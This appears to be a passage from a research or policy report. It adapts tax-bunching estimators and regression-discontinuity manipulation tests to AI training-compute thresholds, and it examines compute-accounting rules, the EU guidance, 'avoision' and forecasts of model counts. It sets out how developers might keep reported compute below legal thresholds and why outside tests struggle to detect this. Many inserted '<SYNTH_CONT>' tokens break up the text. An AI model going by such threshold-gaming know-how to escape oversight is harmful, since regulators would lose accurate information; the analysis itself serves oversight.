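The estimates above depend on the counterfactual of 20 runs per bin, and nobody can observe it inside the window. At a kink, the relation between the pile and the response is

B = ∫ h₀(x) dx, taken from T to T + Δ,

where Δ is the width of the band from which developers came. The researcher knows B and wants Δ, but h₀ across the band is also unknown, because the developers who would have been there have moved. Blomquist and Newey (2017), in *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*, made this the centre of their objection: one equation can't determine two unknowns.

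Suppose many developers rent computing clusters of a standard size, and a full-length run on one comes to slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. Without the rule, the band above the threshold might then have held 40 runs per bin. The same 16 extra runs would have come from only 0.4 bins, a response of 5 per cent. If the band would have held 10 per bin, the same pile would imply a response of 20 per cent.

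Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved a general version of this for a kink in the standard model of taxpayers. For any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly. They drew three such distributions, with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, that all produce the same pattern of incomes.

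Defenders of the estimator reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so assuming a straight line causes little error at a small kink. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, because the length of the stretch depends on how strongly people respond, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

A flexible polynomial also fills the window with values that no observation there supports, so it doesn't solve the problem. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, notes that these values may depend almost entirely on cases far from the threshold. Goff also argues that the usual polynomial method is inconsistent. It assumes that the distributions with and without the higher rate are proportional to each other above a kink, but if they were also proportional below it, there could be no pile.

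The objection is mainly about the size of the response. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a pile at a kink shows that people respond to some degree, provided that their preferences are smoothly spread. Without some assumption about the shape of the distribution, even that conclusion fails. Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019) point out in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation* that the pile could be a bump that was always there. For example, if a full-length run on a standard cluster used slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, runs would pile up there even if no developer had thought about the law.

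Notches are better in theory. Bertanha and colleagues proved that the width of the hole determines the elasticity whatever the shape of the distribution, because the far edge marks the person who is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and going past it. The proof assumes a particular formula for preferences and no frictions, so that the hole is completely empty. Blomquist and colleagues reply that real data seldom contain such holes, and the Pakistani data did not.

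For training compute, the width of even a perfectly clean hole would give only the ratio of F to k, which is about 0.05 in the worked example. An F of $5 million with a k of $100 million fits that ratio, and so does an F of $500,000 with a k of $10 million. Tax researchers can read the size of the jump from the tax schedule, but no statute states what it costs a developer to comply.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

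Researchers can still limit the range of possible responses by assuming how irregular the unseen distribution could be. Bertanha and colleagues set a maximum slope for it, which limits how many people the band could have held and therefore how wide it must have been to supply the pile. They applied this method to self-employed married taxpayers at a kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low earners. With a cautious limit on the slope, they found an elasticity of at least 0.48, while Saez's straight-line method gave 0.77. In one standard formula for the best top tax rate, an elasticity of 0.48 implies a rate of 48 per cent, and 0.77 implies 37 per cent.

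Blomquist and colleagues instead assumed that the density of preferences inside the window lies between its values at the two edges. They applied this to US tax returns from the 1960s, which Saez had also studied. With a window of $2,000 on each side of the kink, the elasticity could be anything from 0 to 0.385. Widening the window to $4,000 on each side raised the upper limit to 1.516. Researchers usually choose the window by looking at a graph, so their visual judgement can greatly change the estimated range.

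Goff's bounds assume bi-log-concavity, which roughly means that the density may not rise or fall too abruptly relative to the share of cases on either side. For families with self-employment income and at least two children, the bounds put the elasticity at the tax-credit kink between 0.27 and 0.58. Saez's method gave 0.53, near the top of that range. Goff also checked the assumption against data from 27 published bunching studies. It held in most of them and failed mainly in studies of quantities other than income and wealth, such as years of tenure. Training compute is also neither income nor wealth, so the assumption would need a separate check, for instance against training runs from before the law.

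The same approach works for the invented training runs. Suppose a researcher is sure only that each bin near the line would have held between 16 and 24 runs. The excess is then between 12 and 20 runs. Dividing the smallest excess by the highest density gives 0.5 bins, and dividing the largest by the lowest gives 1.25. If the threshold is treated as a kink, an uncertainty of a fifth in the counterfactual therefore widens the estimated response from 10 per cent to a range of 6 to 15 per cent.

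These bounds don't account for chance, which matters more when there are fewer cases. The example has 120 runs within about 40 per cent of the threshold, far more than actually exist. With a tenth as many, a bin would normally hold 2 runs, and 4 in the bin below the threshold would give a b of 1.0, higher than the 0.8 in the full example. But a bin that holds 2 runs on average will hold 4 or more about one time in seven by chance. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the number of cases at the threshold and the uncertainty in the counterfactual alongside any estimate of the response.

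## Testing for a jump at the cutoff

Estimates of excess mass depend on how many cases would have been near the threshold without the rule, which nobody can observe. A density test needs a weaker assumption, that the frequency of cases would have changed gradually across the threshold without the rule. An abrupt change there suggests that the threshold matters, but it does not show how far anyone moved.

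Economists developed these tests to check studies that use a regression discontinuity design. Such a study might measure whether a scholarship helps by comparing students who scored just above the qualifying mark with students who scored just below it, since the two groups should be almost alike. The comparison fails if some students can get their marks raised. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, likened the problem to a doctor who plans to give a heart drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If patients hear of the plan, room A becomes crowded, which is evidence that some of them chose their room to get the drug.

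### Fitting a curve on each side

McCrary's test starts with a fine histogram in which no bar straddles the threshold. The researcher then fits a curve to the heights of the bars, separately on each side, and gives the most weight to the nearest bars. If the two curves reach the threshold at heights f₊ (above) and f₋ (below), the size of the jump is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.

The null hypothesis, which researchers keep unless the data contradict it, is that θ is zero. They usually reject it at the 5 per cent level, which means accepting a false alarm in one out of 20 tests when there is no jump. In McCrary's simulations with no jump and 1,000 to 50,000 cases, the false-alarm rate was between about 4 and 7 per cent.

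AI researchers would have far fewer cases. McCrary's formula for the standard error of θ is

√[ (24/5) × (1/nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ],

where n is the number of cases and h, the bandwidth, is how far from the threshold the researcher looks on each side. The invented training runs in the previous section had a normal frequency of 20 per bin. With a bandwidth of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, which covers runs from about 63 to 158 per cent of the threshold, the standard error is 0.35. The frequency on one side would have to be about twice that on the other before the researcher could reject the null hypothesis. With only 2 runs per bin, it would have to be more than eight times as high, and the formula itself is an approximation for large samples.

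The result also depends on the bandwidth. McCrary thought it best to choose one by looking at the graph, with an automatic rule as a guide. For elections to the US House of Representatives, the rule suggested 0.13 and McCrary used 0.02.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, replace the histogram with the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of cases at or below each value. Its slope is the density, so they fit a smooth curve to it on each side of the threshold and compare the slopes there. The null hypothesis is the same as McCrary's, but the researcher chooses only the bandwidth.

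They tried both tests on the poverty index that the US government used in 1965 to offer 300 poor counties help applying for Head Start, a preschool programme. One version of the new test used 316 counties below the threshold and 221 above it, while McCrary's used the heights of 24 bars on each side. Neither found a jump, which makes sense because federal officials had calculated the index from the 1960 census and the counties could not change it.

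Both tests assume a random sample of a continuous variable. AI models may not be a random sample. If one developer trains five models on the same budget and all five fall just below a threshold, they provide little more evidence than one.

### Scores with few possible values

A benchmark with 50 tasks has only 51 possible scores, so it does not meet the second condition. Frandsen (2017) warned in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data. *rddensity*, the rdpackages software for the newer test, has since added adjustments for repeated values.

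Frandsen's test uses three counts: the number of cases at the threshold and at the values immediately below and above it. If the three expected frequencies lie on a straight line, the middle one is the average of its neighbours and therefore a third of the total. The null hypothesis is that the true share at the threshold is a third, or close to it.

The researcher chooses a number, K, that limits how far the expected count at the threshold can be from the average of its two neighbours. In Frandsen's code, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, a K of 0.2 allows a difference of up to 20 per cent in either direction. The expected count at the threshold can then be anything from 28.6 to 37.5 per cent of the total for all three values.

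Suppose a customer requires a score of 40. Of the 33 models that score 39, 40 or 41, 17 score exactly 40. The probability of 17 or more at the threshold is 2.3 per cent if K is zero, but could be as high as 7.1 per cent if K is 0.2. The scores are therefore evidence of a jump at the 5 per cent level when K is zero but not when it is 0.2, and we cannot tell from the three counts which value is right.

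The test can also miss developers who, to be safe, aim a little above the requirement. If 5 models score 39, 14 score 40 and 23 score 41, exactly a third are at the threshold of 40, even though only 5 scored just below it.

### Counting the nearest cases

A simpler test, which doesn't require fitting a curve, is to count the cases on each side of the threshold within a narrow window and calculate how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each case were equally likely to land on either side. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) gives an example from the 1994 mayoral elections in Turkey. Where the largest Islamic party finished within two percentage points of its main rival, it lost 47 races and won 53. A fair coin tossed 100 times would produce a split at least this uneven about 62 per cent of the time, so the count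 gives no sign of manipulation.

There is no clear rule for the width of the window. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik suggest trying several, one inside another, but a researcher who reports only the most striking result will raise false alarms more often than the stated 5 per cent of the time. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018) instead fixes the number of cases and uses those nearest the threshold. A two-sided test, which looks for an excess on either side, needs at least six cases at the 5 per cent level, because five cases would all fall on the same side by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

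For a compute threshold, the concern is an excess below the cutoff, so a one-sided test is enough. The table shows what this test can detect at the 5 per cent level.

| Models in the window | Number that must be below | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection if the true share below is 70% | Chance of detection if it is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% | 54% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% | 93% |
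| 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 81% | over 99% |

If eight of 10 models fell below the threshold, the result would not be significant at the 5 per cent level, because a fair coin gives eight or more heads in 10 tosses 5.5 per cent of the time. If manipulation raised the true share below the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent, two in five of the models that would otherwise have been above it must have moved. That is a lot of manipulation, but a researcher with 10 models would miss it 85 per cent of the time.

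A statistically insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that nobody is gaming a threshold. If five of 10 models are below the threshold, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from 19 to 81 per cent. Even economists with much larger samples have this problem. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests with data from 36 publications, and in over 44 per cent of them could not rule out an upward jump of 50 per cent in the density. Fitzgerald concluded that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in such studies, but these results show only that the data could not rule it out.

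### When an even split is the wrong expectation

The calculations above assume that, without gaming, half the models would be below the threshold. This is wrong if the frequency of models rises or falls across the window. Suppose that each doubling of compute contains half as many training runs as the one before. In a window from half the threshold to twice the threshold, two-thirds of the runs would then be below it. With 20 runs, the number below the threshold would reach the required 15 about 30 per cent of the time, even without gaming.

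Narrowing the window reduces the error. Between 91 and 110 per cent of the threshold, the expected share of runs below the threshold is only 52 per cent, but this window would contain two or three runs instead of 20. Bugni and Canay face the same trade-off, and when the density is steep their rule selects fewer cases, because a steep slope looks much like a jump.

The researcher could instead keep the wide window and test against two-thirds, which would require 18 of the 20 runs to be below the cutoff for a significant result. But the two-thirds comes from an estimate of the slope, so the test again depends on what the distribution would have been without manipulation, which can't be observed. If the frequency rises across the window, a test against one-half can hide manipulation. For example, if only a third of runs would normally be below the cutoff, manipulation that raised the share to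 a half would produce an even split, and the test would not detect it.

The scale used to set the window also matters. A window from 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP extends equally far on both sides of the threshold, but if runs are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, 63 per cent of the runs in the window will be below the threshold even without manipulation.

This is a serious problem for a new test whose null hypothesis is symmetry. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) bases the test on the law that, in many sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Investigators often treat departures from Benford's law as a sign of invented figures, but this test uses only the law's nine proportions and does not require the data's own digits to follow them. Cerqueti and Ventura divide the cases on each side of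 the threshold into groups, with 30.1 per cent in the nearest group, 17.6 per cent in the next, and so on. They then divide the nearest group in the same way, and continue towards the threshold for as long as the data still fit the proportions closely.

If the distribution is symmetrical, matching groups on the two sides end at equal distances from the threshold. A second version of the test checks whether equal distances contain the same shares of cases. Both versions need many distinct values, or the procedure finds no usable window. The critical value also depends on the number of cases, and Cerqueti and Ventura say they have not settled how to set it. The method would therefore be a poor fit for a few dozen training runs.

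Cerqueti and Ventura applied the test to the Turkish elections and to a Colombian student aid programme. It indicated asymmetry in both, although conventional tests had found no jump in either. They present this as extra caution, but asymmetry is unsurprising in the Turkish data, where the Islamic party lost in 2,314 municipalities and won in 315. In their own simulation, one of their two measures indicated asymmetry 95 per cent of the time when they viewed symmetrical, unmanipulated data through an uneven window.

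There is no reason to expect training compute to be distributed symmetrically around 10^26 FLOP, and a distribution that is symmetrical in FLOP will not be symmetrical in log FLOP. A density that is continuous in FLOP is also continuous in log FLOP, so continuity is a more sensible null hypothesis for compute than symmetry.

### When the figures are estimates

Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. Suppose their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of two. A model at 95 per cent of the threshold is only 0.022 below it on this scale, or 0.074 standard deviations. The estimate will put this model above the threshold about 47 per cent of the time, almost as often as below it.

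Errors of this size hide a spike. In the previous section's example, the bin just below the threshold held 36 runs and the bin just above held 8, when each would normally hold 20. If a researcher had only estimates of these runs, the expected counts in the two bins would be 20.03 and 19.99. The errors scatter the 16 extra runs so widely that they add only about one to each nearby bin. They also scatter the shortfall from above the threshold over almost the same range, so the two nearly cancel.

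Even much better estimates would not be good enough. With a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 12 per cent, the expected counts would be 23 below the cutoff and 18 above it. Chance alone would produce at least that large an excess below the cutoff about one time in four.

A researcher could not easily make up for these errors with more data. Suppose that 70 per cent of models are 5 per cent below the threshold and 30 per cent are 5 per cent above it. With factor-of-two errors in the estimates, only 51 per cent of the models would appear to be below it. The researcher would need roughly 10,000 models for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from an even split.

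Noise hides manipulation less when it affects only the manipulated values. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) describes a teacher who raises only failing marks. If the teacher cannot control exactly where the new marks land, they scatter and the bunch above the pass mark disappears. The gap below the pass mark remains, because the marks the teacher did not change are still accurate. Outside estimates of compute add noise to every model's figure, so they hide both the gap and the bunch.

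### Opposite movements and laws with two thresholds

A density test can detect only net movement across a threshold. McCrary imagines teachers whose marking decides which students must attend summer school. They fail some students who had barely passed but would benefit from going, and pass an equal number who had barely failed but would be harmed by it. Because the two groups are the same size, the density has no jump, even though the teachers have falsified many marks.

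Frandsen found manipulation in both directions in close votes on whether to unionize. It favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees these votes, and unions at other times. A researcher who combined the two periods might have found a much smaller jump, or none. The same could happen with training compute if large companies kept their runs below 10^26 FLOP to avoid duties while start-ups overstated theirs to impress investors.

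Opposite movements are harder to notice when a law combines two metrics, as California's does with compute and revenue. On a chart with one metric on each axis, the developers with the heavier duties are in one corner, inside an L-shaped boundary. A test of compute alone would include many small companies that have little reason to avoid the threshold, which would dilute any jump among the large ones. Testing compute and revenue separately gives two chances of a false alarm. If the researcher measures each developer's distance from the boundary and runs a single test, an excess of developers outside one arm can offset an excess inside the other.

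*Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) develops a test for such cases. The null hypothesis is that the density has no jump anywhere along the boundary. One example is a Chinese health survey that classed people as having high blood pressure if either of two readings reached its threshold. The researcher selects the people nearest the boundary and finds the point on it closest to each of them. The researcher then uses a computer to group neighbouring points, first coarsely and then more finely, and find the group with the most uneven split between the two sides. To see whether chance could explain this imbalance, the researcher assigns people to sides by simulated coin tosses thousands of times and compares the resulting imbalances with the observed one.

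In their simulations, Bugni and colleagues placed 4 per cent of the cases near the boundary to imitate manipulation. Dividing the cases into groups revealed opposite movements that a single count along the whole boundary would miss. When the manipulation went the same way everywhere, the single count worked well and grouping helped less.

*Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Samiahulin, 2026) uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether the density rises or falls at each part of the boundary. It then reverses the falls, so that all the jumps point the same way and add up, and applies an ordinary density test to the result.

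Neither method solves the problem of having too few developers. The smallest samples in Bugni and colleagues' simulations had 500 cases, and false alarms became too frequent when the test used a large fraction of the sample. Samiahulin examined a standard method for detecting jumps in an average outcome along a boundary, which is a related problem. The method's false alarm rate was meant to be 5 per cent, but it was 37 per cent with 1,000 observations and 7.5 per cent with 20,000.

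Compute and revenue also have different units. To select the developers nearest the boundary, a researcher has to decide how many dollars of revenue are equivalent to a given amount of compute, and this choice may change which companies are selected.

### What can cause a jump

Bugni and colleagues caution that rejecting the null hypothesis does not identify the cause of the jump, which may not be manipulation in the everyday sense. McCrary found a clear example in House of Representatives votes from 1857 to 2004, where the density jumped at the share of votes needed to pass a bill. Miscounting is not needed to explain the jump, because members can trade votes and the bills most likely to reach a vote are those that their supporters expect to pass narrowly.

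Retakes can produce a jump even when nobody can control a score precisely. Ishihara and Sawada point out that if students may retake an exam only after failing, some move from below the pass mark to above it and none move the other way. An AI supplier that repeats a benchmark only after failing it would create the same pattern, even if it ran every test honestly and never changed the model.

A density test is no better than an estimate of excess mass at showing why training runs ended up just below 10^26 FLOP. It uses only the recorded figures, so the same figures would give the same result whether or not developers had responded to the law.

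## Training compute limits

A density test uses the recorded figures without checking how they were calculated. Someone has to calculate training compute before it can be recorded, and two careful people can reach totals on opposite sides of a threshold for the same model.

### Two ways to calculate the figure

One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual rule of thumb is therefore

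training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 4 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the developer ran 10,000 chips for 28 days, it used 6.72 million chip-hours. Assuming a peak of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and 1.02 × 10^25 at 42 per cent, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider working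 from the size of a data centre could not distinguish 40 from 42 per cent.

The two methods can also disagree when every input is exact. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. At most, this repeats the whole prediction step, which raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The chips in the example would then perform 1.28 × 10^25 operations, while the rule of thumb would still give 0.96 × 10^25 because it leaves out the repeated work. A law that refers only to the computation "used" for training does not specify whether the repeated work counts.

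### What belongs in the total

The main training run is only one part of a project. The table adds invented figures for the other parts to the same example.

| Part of the project | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Later training stages | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Generating synthetic training text | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Runs that the developer discarded | 0.40 | 1.49 |
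| Calculations repeated to save memory | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| Output of a larger "teacher" model | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| Training the teacher | 3.00 | 5.61 |

Depending on which compute is counted, a report could place the project just below the European threshold or more than five times above it without misstating any number.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything in the table. Their main principle is that developers should include all the computation they use on a project, whether or not the finished model needed it. They were responding to the only public guidelines they knew of, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum recommended leaving out discarded runs and repeated calculations, which would remove 0.72 × 10^25 FLOP in the example. Casper and colleagues argue that this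 would let developers exclude substantial parts of their work from oversight. Both sides have a stake in the rules. The Forum's members would have to obey them, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter ones, employed one of the three researchers and funded the other two.

**Later training stages.** After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model by training it further on selected examples or rewarding good answers. For years these stages took so little computation that leaving them out hardly changed the total. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, the research group Epoch AI estimated that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act. It also estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training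 compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

Small later training stages can also improve a model out of proportion to the compute they use. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of the original compute, though it can't be sure of either point. Part of the gain came from giving o1 more time to work on each answer.

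That comparison weakens the case for one otherwise sensible proposal. The 2023 US executive order, now defunct, required reports on models above 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because earlier experiments found a statistically significant gain, of about 2 per cent, at 14.4 per cent. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, this rule would have excluded the training behind a much larger gain. The count would also jump at 15 per cent. For a model with an original run of 0.90 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning worth 14 per cent of that would leave the count at 0.90 × 10^26, but 16 per cent would raise it to 1.04 × 10^26. California's later law avoids the problem by including all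 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

European law counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, and the American order did not, according to Epoch AI. For phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of such text, generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Most models would use much less, but even a smaller share could push a project over a threshold it was already near.

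The boundary of synthetic data is less clear. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to write whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and grade human-written text, and train separate reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning. A strict reading of "generating data" covers only some of this work. When the generating model belongs to another company, as with phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the developer may not know how much computation its queries used. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price paid and the market value of computing time.

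**Distillation from a larger model.** In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the internal output of a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The teacher in the table has 500 billion parameters. Running it over the student's 8 trillion tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as the student's own training. Training the teacher on 10 trillion tokens took another 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

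Casper and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It put the direct cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, a model that V3 had partly learned from. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. The omitted cost was probably not that large, because DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's own base model and later put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000. A rule that adds the teacher's compute to each model's total could also count some compute twice, because V3 and R1 share one expensive training run. If a company distils five students from one teacher, the rule has to either count the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP toward every student or find a way to divide it among them.

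**Reuse of an earlier model.** A developer can add parameters to a trained model and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. They found that the AI Act did not regulate cases in which the models before and after expansion are both below the compute threshold. In distillation, where a teacher model is used to train another, they found that the Act left open whether to count the teacher's compute if the teacher is itself below the threshold. They propose adjusting the total for the compute that reuse saves, which they estimate at 20 to 76 per cent for expansion and up to about tenfold for distillation and similar methods.

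Such an adjustment turns the number from a count of operations performed into an estimate of how many a developer would have needed to reach the same result from scratch. This estimate can be very uncertain. A run of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP would become 0.75 × 10^25 with a saving of 20 per cent and 2.5 × 10^25 with a saving of 76 per cent, so the choice of correction would decide the model's legal status. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates of these savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

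Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for all of them, since comparing the versions is part of developing the final model. They accept that some cases have no clear answer, such as basic research that a company later uses in many models. A developer that assigns such work to a general research budget lowers the compute total for each product, but it may have accounted for research this way long before any law made the total important.

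Casper and colleagues also propose two exemptions. The first covers models and data that other people have released openly, partly because the amount of computation that went into them may be unknown. A developer might still have to count its own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and continue training it without counting the earlier computation. The second exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to skip safety work. But safety training often makes a model more useful too, so someone must decide whether a given run qualifies. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, so that an auditor can at least see what the total leaves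 out.

### The European guidance and its second threshold

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission accepted both the model-based and hardware-based methods above. It allowed providers to give an estimate if, in their best judgement, it was accurate to within 30 per cent.

A margin of this size is reasonable for a quantity with so many uncertain parts, but it is large compared with the gaps that matter near the threshold. A provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. Any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true figure on either side of the 10^25 threshold. If a later audit finds a total 20 per cent higher than the provider's, that therefore does not prove misreporting.

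The permitted margin of error can create bunching in reported figures, whereas an outsider's errors fall on both sides of the truth and blur any bunching, as the previous section showed. A provider with two defensible estimates, 0.95 and 1.05 × 10^25, can choose which to report. If many providers in that position chose the lower one, the reported figures would show clear bunching, even though every figure was within the permitted error and no training run had changed, so even a sharp jump in reported figures may not reflect the size of the models.

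In the guidelines, the Commission also suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Treating every such company as a provider would place the full duties on thousands of businesses that make small adjustments.

This is a second threshold, with its own running variable, and it is set at a third of the original model's training compute. For an original of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 0.4 × 10^25, and for one of 6 × 10^25 it is 2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Crossing this second threshold brings a new legal role with duties attached, so it is a notch, and a researcher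 who looked only at 10^25 would miss any response to it. Under a similar rule in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Outsiders would find bunching at the one-third line even harder to measure than at 10^25, because they would have to estimate both parts of the ratio. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The rule may still help a regulator, because it can give two parties opposite interests in the same number. The original provider may want its total to be low, to stay below 10^25, while a company modifying the model would like that total to be high, because it could then do more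 work before becoming a provider. The two can check each other, much as buyers and sellers did in the Spanish invoices.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks more broadly at how companies might respond to the AI Act through "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It sorts avoision by whether the company places itself outside the law's scope, within one of its exemptions, or in a category with lighter duties. Both compute thresholds belong to the third type, because the 10^25 line helps determine a model's risk category and the one-third rule determines whether a company is a provider.

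One of Yew and colleagues' historical examples resembles the problem of uncounted compute. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were technically not genetically modified. A developer could likewise get much the same result by replacing counted training with uncounted work, though it might equally choose that method because it works better. Yew and colleagues relied on such precedents because, as they acknowledge, there was little documentation of avoision under the AI Act when they wrote. Their taxonomy shows where a company would have an opportunity for avoision, but it is not evidence that any developer has taken one.

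### Where models lie

Most of what outsiders know about the training compute of AI models comes from Epoch AI's databases. For some models, Epoch AI can calculate the total from the parameter and token counts that the developer has published. For many others, including most of the leading closed models, it has to estimate the total from hardware, cost or performance. Its estimate for o1, for instance, relied on guesses about which model OpenAI had started from and how much training followed.

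*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used one of these databases to forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. The table shows this forecast alongside two earlier counts.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 20 | None known | Epoch AI's data, in Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Epoch AI's data, in Kumar and Manning |
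| End of 2028, forecast | 103 to 306, median 165 | 45 to 148, median 81 | Kumar and Manning |

The forecast starts from the total computing power available for AI, which Kumar and Manning expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They averaged a published estimate of 3.4 with the 6.3 they found in the historical data, giving the published estimate three times the weight. They assumed that training released models would take 40 per cent of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. Each range in the table has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number if these assumptions hold.

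Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* also cites the forecast of over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. That forecast is compatible with Kumar and Manning's, but to reach 200, the number of models would have to more than double in about a year from their median for the end of 2028.

Neither forecast predicts how many models the laws will cover. Kumar and Manning note that the European rules would not apply to models available only outside Europe, and might not apply to image and video generators. However, their count leaves out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it.

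Researchers also cannot detect bunching from counts of models above a line alone. They need counts in equal windows on each side, such as from half the threshold to twice its value, and an expected split for comparison. Kumar and Manning found that no standard distribution clearly fitted the historical data, but their allocation trend offers a rough guide to that split. In the years they studied, models ten times larger received, as a group, between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute. Since total compute rose roughly in proportion to model size, the number of models in each group would be about the same. Models would then be spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, with between 48 and 52 per cent of those in the two windows below the threshold.

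This holds only well below the largest run of the year. Suppose the largest run is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Models can then fall anywhere in the window below the 10^26 threshold, but only in about the lowest quarter of the window above it, because no run was larger. Even if no developer responded to the law, about 79 per cent of the models in the two windows would be below the threshold. With 20 models, the simple counting test in the previous section would falsely indicate bunching about three times in four.

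In December 2024, when the counts in the table begin, every known model was below the 10^26 threshold because training runs, though growing four- or fivefold a year, had not yet reached it. This could have been mistaken for manipulation, since the American executive order had attached a reporting duty to the same figure for over a year. By April 2025, two runs had passed the threshold. The largest models were well above 10^25 by then, so an even split between runs just above and just below that threshold is a better starting assumption there. However, a trend fitted across several powers of ten cannot rule out a local cluster of runs.

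The database also includes only models that meet at least one test of importance, such as over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Kumar and Manning warn that this leaves out many models far smaller than the leading ones. The cost test should admit most models near 10^25 FLOP, since 6.7 million chip-hours at $2 an hour come to over $13 million, but only if somebody knows or can estimate the cost. A medium-sized model may be missing if its developer publishes nothing about it. Entries also lag behind releases by some months, so Kumar and Manning did not fit their forecast to the data for 2024.

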